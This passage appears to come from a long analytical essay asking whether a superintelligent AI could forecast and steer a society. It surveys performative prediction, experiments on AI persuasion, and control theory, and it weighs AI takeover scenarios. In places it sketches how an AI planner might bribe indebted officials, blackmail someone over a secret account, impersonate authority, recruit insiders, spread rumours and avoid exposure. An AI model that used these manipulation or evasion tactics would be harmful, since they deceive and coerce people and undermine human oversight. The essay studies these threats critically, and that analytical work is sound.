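The stable model is exactly right about both groups. The optimal model is wrong about both but still has the smaller error, because it drives more of the risky borrowers into default, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models are close together when people react weakly. But a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy still has some incentive to change the world. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson study this incentive in an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions but can influence the world through them. The remedy they examine, stop-gradients, trains the AI in a way that ignores its own influence,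 so that it ends up at a fixed point.

Later researchers have relaxed many of the original assumptions. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner's review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes versions in which several organisations retrain at once or people lose trust in a model after it has been wrong. Retraining still settles in these cases if people's reactions are mild enough.

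Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong reactions. His example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the highest predictions the most prominent places. Say that

watch time = a × quality + b × prediction.

If b is more than 1, the predictions grow at each retraining and never settle. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions fixes this if it is big enough compared with b. The predictions are then the wrong size, but they still rank the videos by quality, even if the site influences watch time much more than quality does.

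Hardt also shows that a forecaster can skip the waiting. In the election example, a pollster who starts at 0.40 and keeps republishing the latest result will publish 0.40, 0.48 and 0.496. The changes are 0.08 and 0.016. The second is 0.2 times the first, and this ratio measures how strongly voters react. The pollster can use it to calculate the fixed point, 0.50, and publish that immediately. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same from one round to the next. If public opinion is also shifting for other reasons, two steps are not enough to separate the causes.

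Learning by experiment has a drawback too. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the forecaster's sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. A planner who tested an announcement in one town could therefore be badly misled about how the whole country would respond.

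These results suggest that forecasters can treat reflexivity as one more quantity to estimate, which makes it less of a barrier to forecasting. However, most of them concern a model that an organisation can retrain repeatedly on the same kind of case, such as loans or videos, whereas a particular coup happens only once.

### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper, who taught Soros, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. His main argument against predicting history is different. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued roughly as follows.

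1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since nobody could have forecast twentieth-century warfare without foreseeing nuclear weapons. The case for premise 2 is that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper extended this argument to machines, holding that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results. If he is right, greater intelligence would not remove this limit.

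The usual reply is that people can often predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA within 15 years. It finished in 2003, though nobody in 1990 could have written down the sequence. Forecasters can also extend trends to predict next year's score on an AI benchmark without knowing how engineers will achieve it. They have often been wrong about AI, but the most successful came close enough to show that such forecasts are possible. So premise 2 is true of the content of discoveries but not of many other facts about them. That is a problem for the conclusion, because a planner may need to know only that its opponents will probably have better sensors in five years.

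Another reply to Popper applies especially to a superintelligence. His argument limits what a predictor can know about its *own* future discoveries, but it doesn't stop someone who already knows something from predicting that others will discover it, as a teacher does with pupils. A planner far ahead of human science could foresee many human discoveries because it had already made them. It could also produce new knowledge and choose when to release it, in which case it wouldn't need to forecast the timing of the invention.

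These replies are good, but part of the argument still holds. A planner can't foresee the content of its own later discoveries, which might change its plans or even show that an easier route existed all along. It also couldn't count on staying ahead of opponents with capable AI systems of their own. This is one more reason to doubt a detailed plan that spans decades. Popper thought he had ruled out only the prediction of whatever depends on new knowledge, not all social prediction.

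### What a planner loses and gains

Reflexivity is hardly a problem for a planner that keeps its forecasts to itself and does very little. If an AI privately works out that a minister will resign in March and then waits, nobody reacts to the forecast because nobody knows about it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting society lie in making a good private forecast.

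But a planner has to act on a forecast to benefit from it, and actions are harder to hide than forecasts. An investor can buy £1,000 worth of a company's shares unnoticed, but buying a tenth of the company moves the price and makes other investors wonder who is buying. An AI also risks exposure when it exploits a pattern in people's behaviour. Suppose it finds officials to bribe by looking for people with large debts. Once an investigator notices, the government can start checking its employees' finances, and the method stops working. The more often the AI uses a method, and the more people it uses it on, the sooner others will notice and respond. Its records of how people behaved before they knew about the method may then be a poor guide to how they will behave afterwards.

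However, if people believe what the planner announces, reflexivity gives it a way to influence them that it would not have over comets. Central banks already do this when they announce an inflation target and hope that people will set wages and prices to match. It works best where people adjust their behavior to match what they expect and more than one outcome could sustain itself, because the planner then has to shift only their expectations, and their own behavior brings about the outcome.

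People sometimes act on a rumour they don't fully believe. Biggs points out that a depositor who hears that her bank is failing risks much more by leaving her money there than by moving it. Suppose she has £10,000 in the bank, uninsured, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rumour is true and she will lose everything. Leaving the money there costs her £500 on average, while moving it takes an hour. She should move it even though she thinks the rumour is almost certainly false, and so should every other depositor in her position. Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run, which is partly why governments introduced it. An AI trying to use rumours to steer people would have to find situations that nobody has yet protected like this.

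A false belief can spread very fast when people make money by holding it. Charles Ponzi, a Boston swindler, promised investors a 50 per cent return in 45 days. He paid early investors with the money of later ones, and their profits attracted more people. He had 17 investors in January 1920, and in July about 20,000 people invested. Even after he stopped taking deposits because the authorities were investigating him, most investors left their money with him. The scheme collapsed some weeks later, when a newspaper discovered that he had once been arrested for fraud. Biggs thinks it could have lasted longer without the investigation and the newspaper, but it could not have lasted indefinitely, because Ponzi had no real business that could fund the returns.

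A planner that needed people to believe something false would face the same two dangers, exposure and running out of money. It would be safer if its announcements were true, or became true once enough people acted on them.

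## How strong the known levers on people are

A planner that can forecast a society, including how people will react to the forecast, still needs ways to influence people as it intends. Social scientists have measured many of these, from reminder letters to conversations with AI, and most of the average effects are small. AI persuades people better than most older methods do, but nearly all the tests have involved only changing people's opinions or getting them to do a small favour.

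### Knowing what an action would do

An accurate prediction can be useless as a guide to action. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Antibiotics are a good sign of sepsis because doctors prescribe them when they suspect it, but withholding them would not prevent it. The tool still missed two-thirds of cases in use.

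A planner therefore needs to know an action's *causal effect*, which is how much it changes what people would have done anyway. Suppose a party's volunteers visit some voters, and 70 per cent of those people vote, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. The gap has two parts:

gap = effect of the visits + difference that would have existed anyway.

Suppose the volunteers chose people who seemed keen, and 67 per cent of them would have voted without a visit. Then the visits added only 3 points, and the other 17 came from the choice of people. A model could predict turnout very well from past records without separating these two effects. If the volunteers toss a coin to decide whom to visit, the choice of people adds zero on average, which is why causal knowledge usually comes from experiments. An experiment can measure a message's average effect even if chaos in the brain makes each person's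 reply unpredictable.

Detecting small effects takes large experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 50 to 51 per cent, a researcher needs about 40,000 people in each group. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harm that experiments can do to society to limit how fast AI can learn about it. This seems right for economic policy, since no country will let an AI vary its taxes at random as an experiment. It is less convincing for messages, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and chatbot companies can easily vary the replies.

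### Programmes, nudges and campaigns

In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi, who evaluated social programmes, proposed an "iron law" that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" added that better evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Rossi was partly joking, and some programmes do work, but a planner should expect many plausible ideas to fail.

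Published research can exaggerate how well *nudges* work. Nudges are small changes, such as a reworded letter, that leave people free to choose. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials published in academic journals with the full records of two American "nudge units", which had run 126 trials on 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to journals' preference for striking results. Still, a letter is cheap to send, and an effect of 1.4 points means that 14,000 more people in every million do what the organisers want.

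Experts are also poor at guessing which nudges will work. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to make people exercise more, and Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain in a "megastudy" published in 2021. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The most successful gave people a reward worth a few cents for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks. The predictions that Milkman's team collected from behavioural scientists and others were far too optimistic and bore almost no relation to which programmes did best.

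A planner could take some comfort that testing all 54 programmes identified a good one without anyone having to predict it. But some of the winner's lead is probably luck. Even if all 54 had worked equally well, random error would have made the best one look about 2.3 standard errors better than average. A planner would have to test the winner again to learn its real effect.

Political campaigns spend billions trying to change votes, with little effect. In a 2018 paper, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and personal contact had no effect on whom people vote for in a general election. They found exceptions, such as when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites this research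 to support its estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

### Conversations with AI

AI can argue with each voter individually, which no campaign could afford to pay people to do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained.

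The experiments also compared ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

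The last row counts against the idea that an AI would win by finding each person's weak spot. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but in the much larger British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

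Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be only a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

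Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many people think believers ignore evidence. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human.

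The same method can spread a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the first group dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. People with access to their own AI could therefore undo some manipulation if they found out about it.

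Researchers have also tested AI persuasion during real elections. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the two previous elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Rand said that about one person in ten changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

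Some of these numbers need careful interpretation. Canadians who had talked to a model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to one supporting his rival. But that gap combines the effects of two models arguing for opposing candidates, and the pro-Carney group had moved only 5 points from its own earlier answers. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and they gave their voting intentions immediately after the conversation. Voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides, and many would not talk to a political chatbot at all.

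### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had already held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

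| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It didn't significantly improve their results.

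The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

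Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI that needed public support for years would have to keep talking to people, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The conversations could also become less effective as people learn to recognise the method. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a related weakness, in experiments where ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they saw it as politically biased.

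### From opinions to actions

A planner usually cares more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on another website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

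The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 versions of the first experiment. Giving people many facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI mostly changed the minds of people who disagreed, while the signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. So an AI that needs people to act might do better by finding sympathisers than by converting opponents.

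Conversations can also raise money. In the contest with the canvassers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

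An AI can change shopping choices that people may care little about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a free e-book from a selection in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people picked one. With a chatbot that promoted them, 61 per cent did, and most people did not notice the promotion.

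Salvi and colleagues then offered to swap the book for a dollar. Roughly a third of people turned down the dollar and kept the book, whether or not an AI had steered them to it, with no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI had created real conviction. But in a pilot almost everyone had given up their book for two dollars, so the AI had changed a choice that hardly mattered to people.

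Results also vary with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro against one-sided information cards among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People who talked to the AI about investments were more likely to stake a small bonus on their plan. In conversations about health supplements, the AI had no significant effect on what people did. When the researchers told it to use tactics such as fear and guilt in political conversations, it used them in 30 per cent of its replies instead of 9 per cent, but was not significantly more effective.

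Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. As with forecasting, they think people are already close to the limit. They also object that in the usual experiments, participants either lose nothing by being persuaded or are asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

The contest with debaters and canvassers is strong evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in general. But the narrower prediction about self-interest is still untested, because signing a petition or giving £1 is not a real sacrifice, and it will be hard to test because researchers cannot ethically talk people into ruining themselves. Even if the prediction were true, it would be less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI could get someone to do something harmful by changing their beliefs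 about what is good for them. People who send their savings to a fraudster, for example, usually believe the investment is real.

### Would a better model find stronger levers?

Larger models are more persuasive, but size alone adds only 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power. Better training has helped more than size, so this calculation is not a forecast. But current models already reply in under a second, and a superintelligence couldn't make people read any faster, so it would have to persuade them by writing better messages.

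It might do this by predicting which messages will work. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects. For unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. This is impressive for a model from 2023, and much better than the forecasts in the gym study. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, and it was less accurate on megastudies. In addition, most of the experiments measured the average answers of a large sample, which are far easier to predict than one person's decision.

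Even perfect predictions help only if some messages are much stronger than others. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 messages and sends the one with the highest predicted effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the chosen message will beat the average one by about

3.2 × r × s,

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. The eight petition strategies differed from one another by a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. With s = 2, a planner gains about 2.6 points if r is 0.4, and 5.4 points if r is 0.85. A perfect predictor would gain only 6.4. A superintelligence that could merely choose better among ordinary messages would therefore not be much more persuasive than today's AI. It would gain far more if a few very unusual messages had enormous effects, but the experiments so far were not designed to find them.

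### Payment, threat and authority

Argument is often not the strongest way to get people to act. In Sweden in 2021, researchers offered people $24 to get a Covid vaccine, which raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points from about 72 per cent. Nudges made people more likely to say they would get vaccinated but had no clear effect on whether they did. In France that July, President Emmanuel Macron announced that people would need a health pass to enter cafés and restaurants. More than 900,000 people booked a vaccination within about a day. The French case was not an experiment, but no message in the AI studies had an effect on anything like that scale.

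The threat of exposure also changes behaviour. Before a 2006 election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that showed whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past, and promised an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8 per cent in these households and 29.7 per cent in households that received nothing.

An AI would not start with a president's powers, but it could impersonate someone with authority. This can have a large effect, though the effect depends heavily on whether the target can check. In a 1966 experiment, an unknown man who said he was a doctor phoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Twenty-one set out to do it before a researcher stopped them. In a 1977 repeat of the experiment, the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give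 it. More recently, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the firm's finance chief and other colleagues.

Real authority also has limits. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus cites Vladimir Putin, who could pay, threaten and command people but still misjudged how Ukraine would respond to the 2022 invasion. Elkus argues that Putin's subordinates told him what he wanted to hear, and that clever people tend to underestimate how hard it is to get others to do what they want. An AI that ruled by fear could also get false reports, as Soviet planners did. Elkus accepts that these difficulties don't decisively refute AI takeover scenarios.

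### A few people in the right place

Most of these figures are averages over members of the public, so they matter much more to a planner who wants to win an election than to one who needs a password from a particular engineer. A well-chosen action can have a strong effect on one person even if its average effect is small. Suppose a message threatens to reveal a secret bank account, and only one person in 10,000 has one. If that person becomes 80 percentage points more likely to obey and everyone else ignores the message, the average effect is 0.008 percentage points. An experiment of ordinary size would not detect this, even though the message would give the planner strong influence over an official who has such an account.

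There is no evidence yet that anyone can reliably find such actions. Personal information made the AI in the British experiments only slightly more persuasive, and simulated copies of real people have been poor at predicting how those people differ from others. A superintelligence that could read private messages might do much better, but no published experiment has tested this.

Spying shows how much one person can matter and how hard it is to find that person. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of American agents for more than $2 million, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Ames had approached Soviet intelligence himself in 1985. John Walker of the US Navy and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of Moscow's other most valuable sources, had also volunteered.

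A planner who can't wait for volunteers has to approach people, and some of them will report it. Suppose each person approached has a 3 per cent chance of agreeing and a 10 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, and otherwise does nothing. If the planner keeps trying new people, the chance that someone agrees before anyone raises the alarm is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10),

or about 23 per cent. If better information about people doubled the chance of agreement to 6 per cent, the planner would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, and would still be more likely to get caught first.

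## Steering by feedback instead of by forecast

A planner whose forecasts soon fail can still steer if it keeps checking the results and correcting its course. This is the best reply to the argument from unpredictability. A driver going from London to Leeds can't plan how far to turn the wheel at each moment, but gets there by watching the road. Feedback also has limits, some of which engineers can calculate.

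### A system that doubles its errors

Take a version of the model of steering in which the state is a single number:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the distance between the society and the planner's target, u is the planner's correction, and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The system is unstable because the 2 doubles any uncorrected error at each step.

Suppose the planner starts exactly on target and follows an open-loop plan. It has no reason to expect disturbances in one direction more than the other, so its best plan is to do nothing. Even though the planner knows the rule perfectly, a single disturbance of 1 in the first step grows to 2, then 4, and reaches 512 after ten steps. If a disturbance of 1 arrives at every step, the error is 1,023 after ten steps and more than a million after twenty.

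Now let the planner look at x(t) before each correction and choose u(t) = −2x(t). Then

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 2x(t) + w(t) = w(t),

and the error never exceeds 1, even after a million steps. The planner hasn't forecast a single disturbance. It needed only an accurate reading, a correction that works immediately, and enough understanding of the system to know what one step would do.

Road traffic is a social example. Gershenson thinks nobody can predict a vehicle's position much more than two minutes ahead, because drivers react to one another and to whatever is in the road. Engineers often set traffic lights for the average flow they expect. He proposes that each light instead favour whichever street has more demand at that moment, and reports that this cuts waiting times by more than half.

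### How much the planner has to see

The planner in this example had perfect readings. A result called the *data-rate theorem* gives the least information that would do. Suppose the planner knows only that the error lies between −C and C. One step doubles that range, and the disturbance adds up to 1 on each side. If an observer can send one of M different messages at each step, the best use of them is to divide the range into M equal parts and report which part x is in. The planner then aims its correction at the middle of that part, and the new range is

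C(next) = 2C/M + 1.

With M = 2, which is one bit per step, this is C + 1, so the range grows for ever. With more messages it settles at 1/(1 − 2/M):

| Messages per step | Bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.14 |
| Exact reading | Unlimited | 1 |

If errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the planner needs more than log₂(a) bits per step on average, so more than one bit when a = 2. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that a fixed set of messages must contain at least ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages, or three when a = 2, and shows that this number is enough even when disturbances are occasionally huge. The paper's controller normally works much as above, but checks from time to time whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the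 controller stops correcting and searches ever wider ranges until it finds the error.

The theorem connects predictability, legibility and control. The larger a is, the faster the system becomes unpredictable, because a forecaster loses log₂(a) bits of information about it at every step. This loss is why the prediction horizon is finite. Steering requires observations that replace those bits at least as fast as they are lost, so a less predictable society has to be more legible if anyone is to steer it.

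It also needs faster levers. If the corrections in the example take effect d steps late, even perfect readings leave a worst error of

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1.

That is 3 for a delay of one step, 63 for five and 2,047 for ten. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) derives the worst error when delay and limited data occur together, and finds that it grows rapidly with both the delay and the instability. The delay in this result is the net delay, which is the time an action takes to work minus any advance warning of the disturbance. A planner with enough warning is therefore constrained only by the data limit.

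Steering by feedback therefore still requires forecasts, but they only need to cover the delay before feedback arrives, not the whole plan. Whether a delay counts as long depends on how fast errors grow. New infections take roughly two weeks to show up in hospital figures. In that time, an epidemic that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold, while a population that doubles every 30 years barely changes.

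The data requirement is surprisingly small. A planner has to add up the bits needed for each quantity that can grow out of control, but can ignore those that settle down by themselves, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). A society with 1,000 quantities that each doubled every day would need a little over 1,000 bits a day, less than a short email. This weakens the argument that a planner would have to record nearly everything. But the bits have to describe the right quantities accurately. A yes-or-no report that is randomly wrong 11 per cent of the time carries only half a bit. The simple formula also assumes that errors grow at a fixed rate. For other systems, staying near a point and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, according to the 2019 paper.

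### Small pushes on a chaotic system

Physicists once disagreed about whether anyone could control chaos. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes a slogan of the mathematician John von Neumann from about 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that a small push on a chaotic system leads only to a different chaotic motion.

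Von Neumann turned out to be right about a large class of systems. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method for controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular motions that it could follow forever, but small disturbances easily knock it off them. The controller watches the system to find these motions and chooses one. It waits until the system happens to come close to that motion, then makes a tiny adjustment at each pass to keep it there.

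The chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step shows how this works. If x is 0.75, the next value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it never changes. But errors near 0.75 roughly double at each step, so 0.76 leads to 0.730 and then to 0.789. A controller that could change the multiplier slightly could correct such an error. When x is 0.76, multiplying by 4.11 instead of 4 brings the next value back to 0.75, and after that the controller only has to cancel small disturbances as they arrive.

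If the controller can change the multiplier by no more than about 3 per cent, it has to wait until x comes within 0.01 of 0.75, which takes about 70 steps on average. With a limit of 0.3 per cent, the average wait is about 700 steps. Ott and colleagues also found in their simulations that smaller limits led to longer waits. An occasional large disturbance, they found, can knock the system away from the target point, after which it moves chaotically until it happens to return.

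*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that experimenters have since used the method on systems including a vibrating metal ribbon, a laser and a chemical reaction. Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage, because tiny adjustments can switch a chaotic system between many different motions, whereas a system with one stable motion would need a large push to change its behavior.

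Foresight can also reduce the force needed to steer a system. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a controller for Lorenz's simplified model of moving air. The model's state normally switches between two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings, but small pushes kept it in one of them. The further ahead the controller planned, the smaller the pushes could be, because chaos amplified them. A superintelligence with better short-range forecasts would therefore need less power to get the same result.

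These systems are very different from a society, or even from the weather. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reported no known published study that had used this kind of forecast-based control on a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. The 1990 method also relies on a system repeatedly returning to nearly the same state, which societies don't seem to do. The control of chaos is good evidence that an unpredictable system can be controllable, but it doesn't provide a way to control a country.

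### Enough responses

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines, animals and organisations), stated another limit in the 1950s. Under his *law of requisite variety*, a controller needs as many different responses as there are different disturbances to cancel.

Suppose a government has three responses to 12 kinds of crisis, and no response leads to the same result in two different crises. Then each result can come from at most three crises, one for each response, so the government can't reduce the number of possible results below 12/3 = 4. If only one result is acceptable, it needs 12 responses. Touchette and Lloyd prove a related limit on observation in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit that a controller learns about a system's state adds at most one bit to the reduction in uncertainty that the best open-loop control,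 which uses no observations, could achieve.

A government needs as much variety as the millions of people it governs only if it has to respond differently to each of them. This limits the argument, which critics of central planning sometimes base on Ashby's law, that no government can have that much variety. A locked door keeps out burglars with any number of different plans. A planner also needs fewer responses if it will accept many results. If any of four results will do, the government in the example may manage with its three responses. A planner can also reduce the variety it faces by making people more alike, as states did when they remade societies to fit their records. An AI that ran thousands of copies of itself would have far more responses available than a cabinet of twenty ministers.

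### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares's chess example is an argument about feedback. The chess engine Stockfish looks some way ahead, makes a move and calculates again after its opponent replies, rather than planning the whole game in advance. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares generalise from this to AI in the real world. They argue that as a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

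A spectator might give no move more than a 20 per cent chance of being played and still be 99 per cent sure that Stockfish will win. The moves decide the result, and the spectator expects Stockfish's to be surprising but good.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but chess suits it unusually well.

- **Both players can see all the pieces.** This matters less than it may seem, because programs have also beaten the best people at Stratego and poker, though they lose more often.
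- **Every move takes effect at once.** An engine that had to choose each move five turns in advance would play terribly, and might often find that its move had become illegal.
- **The sides start level.** With only a king left, Stockfish can't beat anyone, and it will lose to a beginner who knows how to give checkmate with a queen.
- **The rules stay fixed.** A losing player can't add pieces, call in other players or unplug the engine.

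People are also confident about Stockfish because they have seen chess engines win many games. There is no similar record of AI systems trying to control societies. So the chess argument refutes the claims that an AI must be able to foresee every step of a takeover and that we must foresee those steps ourselves before we have reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the AI would win. That depends on how good its position is and how quickly its moves take effect.

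### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay can make a sensible correction harmful, even in a system where errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose a planner wants to hold some quantity at a target, and the error stays the same unless the planner acts. At each step, the planner subtracts the full error shown in its figures. With up-to-date figures, an error of 10 disappears in one step. The table shows what happens if the planner acts on old figures.

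| Step | Figures up to date | One step old | Two steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | −10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

With figures one step old, the planner corrects the error at step 2 but doesn't know it yet, so it subtracts another 10. The error then swings between 10 and −10 forever. With figures two steps old, the swings get bigger. People overcorrect a shower with a long pipe in the same way, because the water temperature changes some time after they turn the tap.

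The planner can remedy this in two ways. It can make smaller corrections, which is safe but slow. Or it can keep track of the corrections it has already made, work out what the error must be by now, and make a single correction. The second method depends on a good model of the system, so a more intelligent planner can do it better. But the planner still can't account for disturbances that have happened since the last reading, and in an unstable system those disturbances grow.

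Feedback also works only if the planner can make large enough corrections. Suppose the limit is 10 in the system that doubles its errors. The planner can easily remove an error of 5. But an error of 12 doubles to 24, the largest correction reduces it to 14, and even a helpful disturbance leaves it at 13. Once the error passes 11, the planner can never bring it back. A planner that notices a problem late may therefore be unable to fix it, however well it reasons from then on.

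Some steps are irreversible from the start, so feedback can't correct them. For example, an AI that reveals its plans to the wrong person can't make that person forget.
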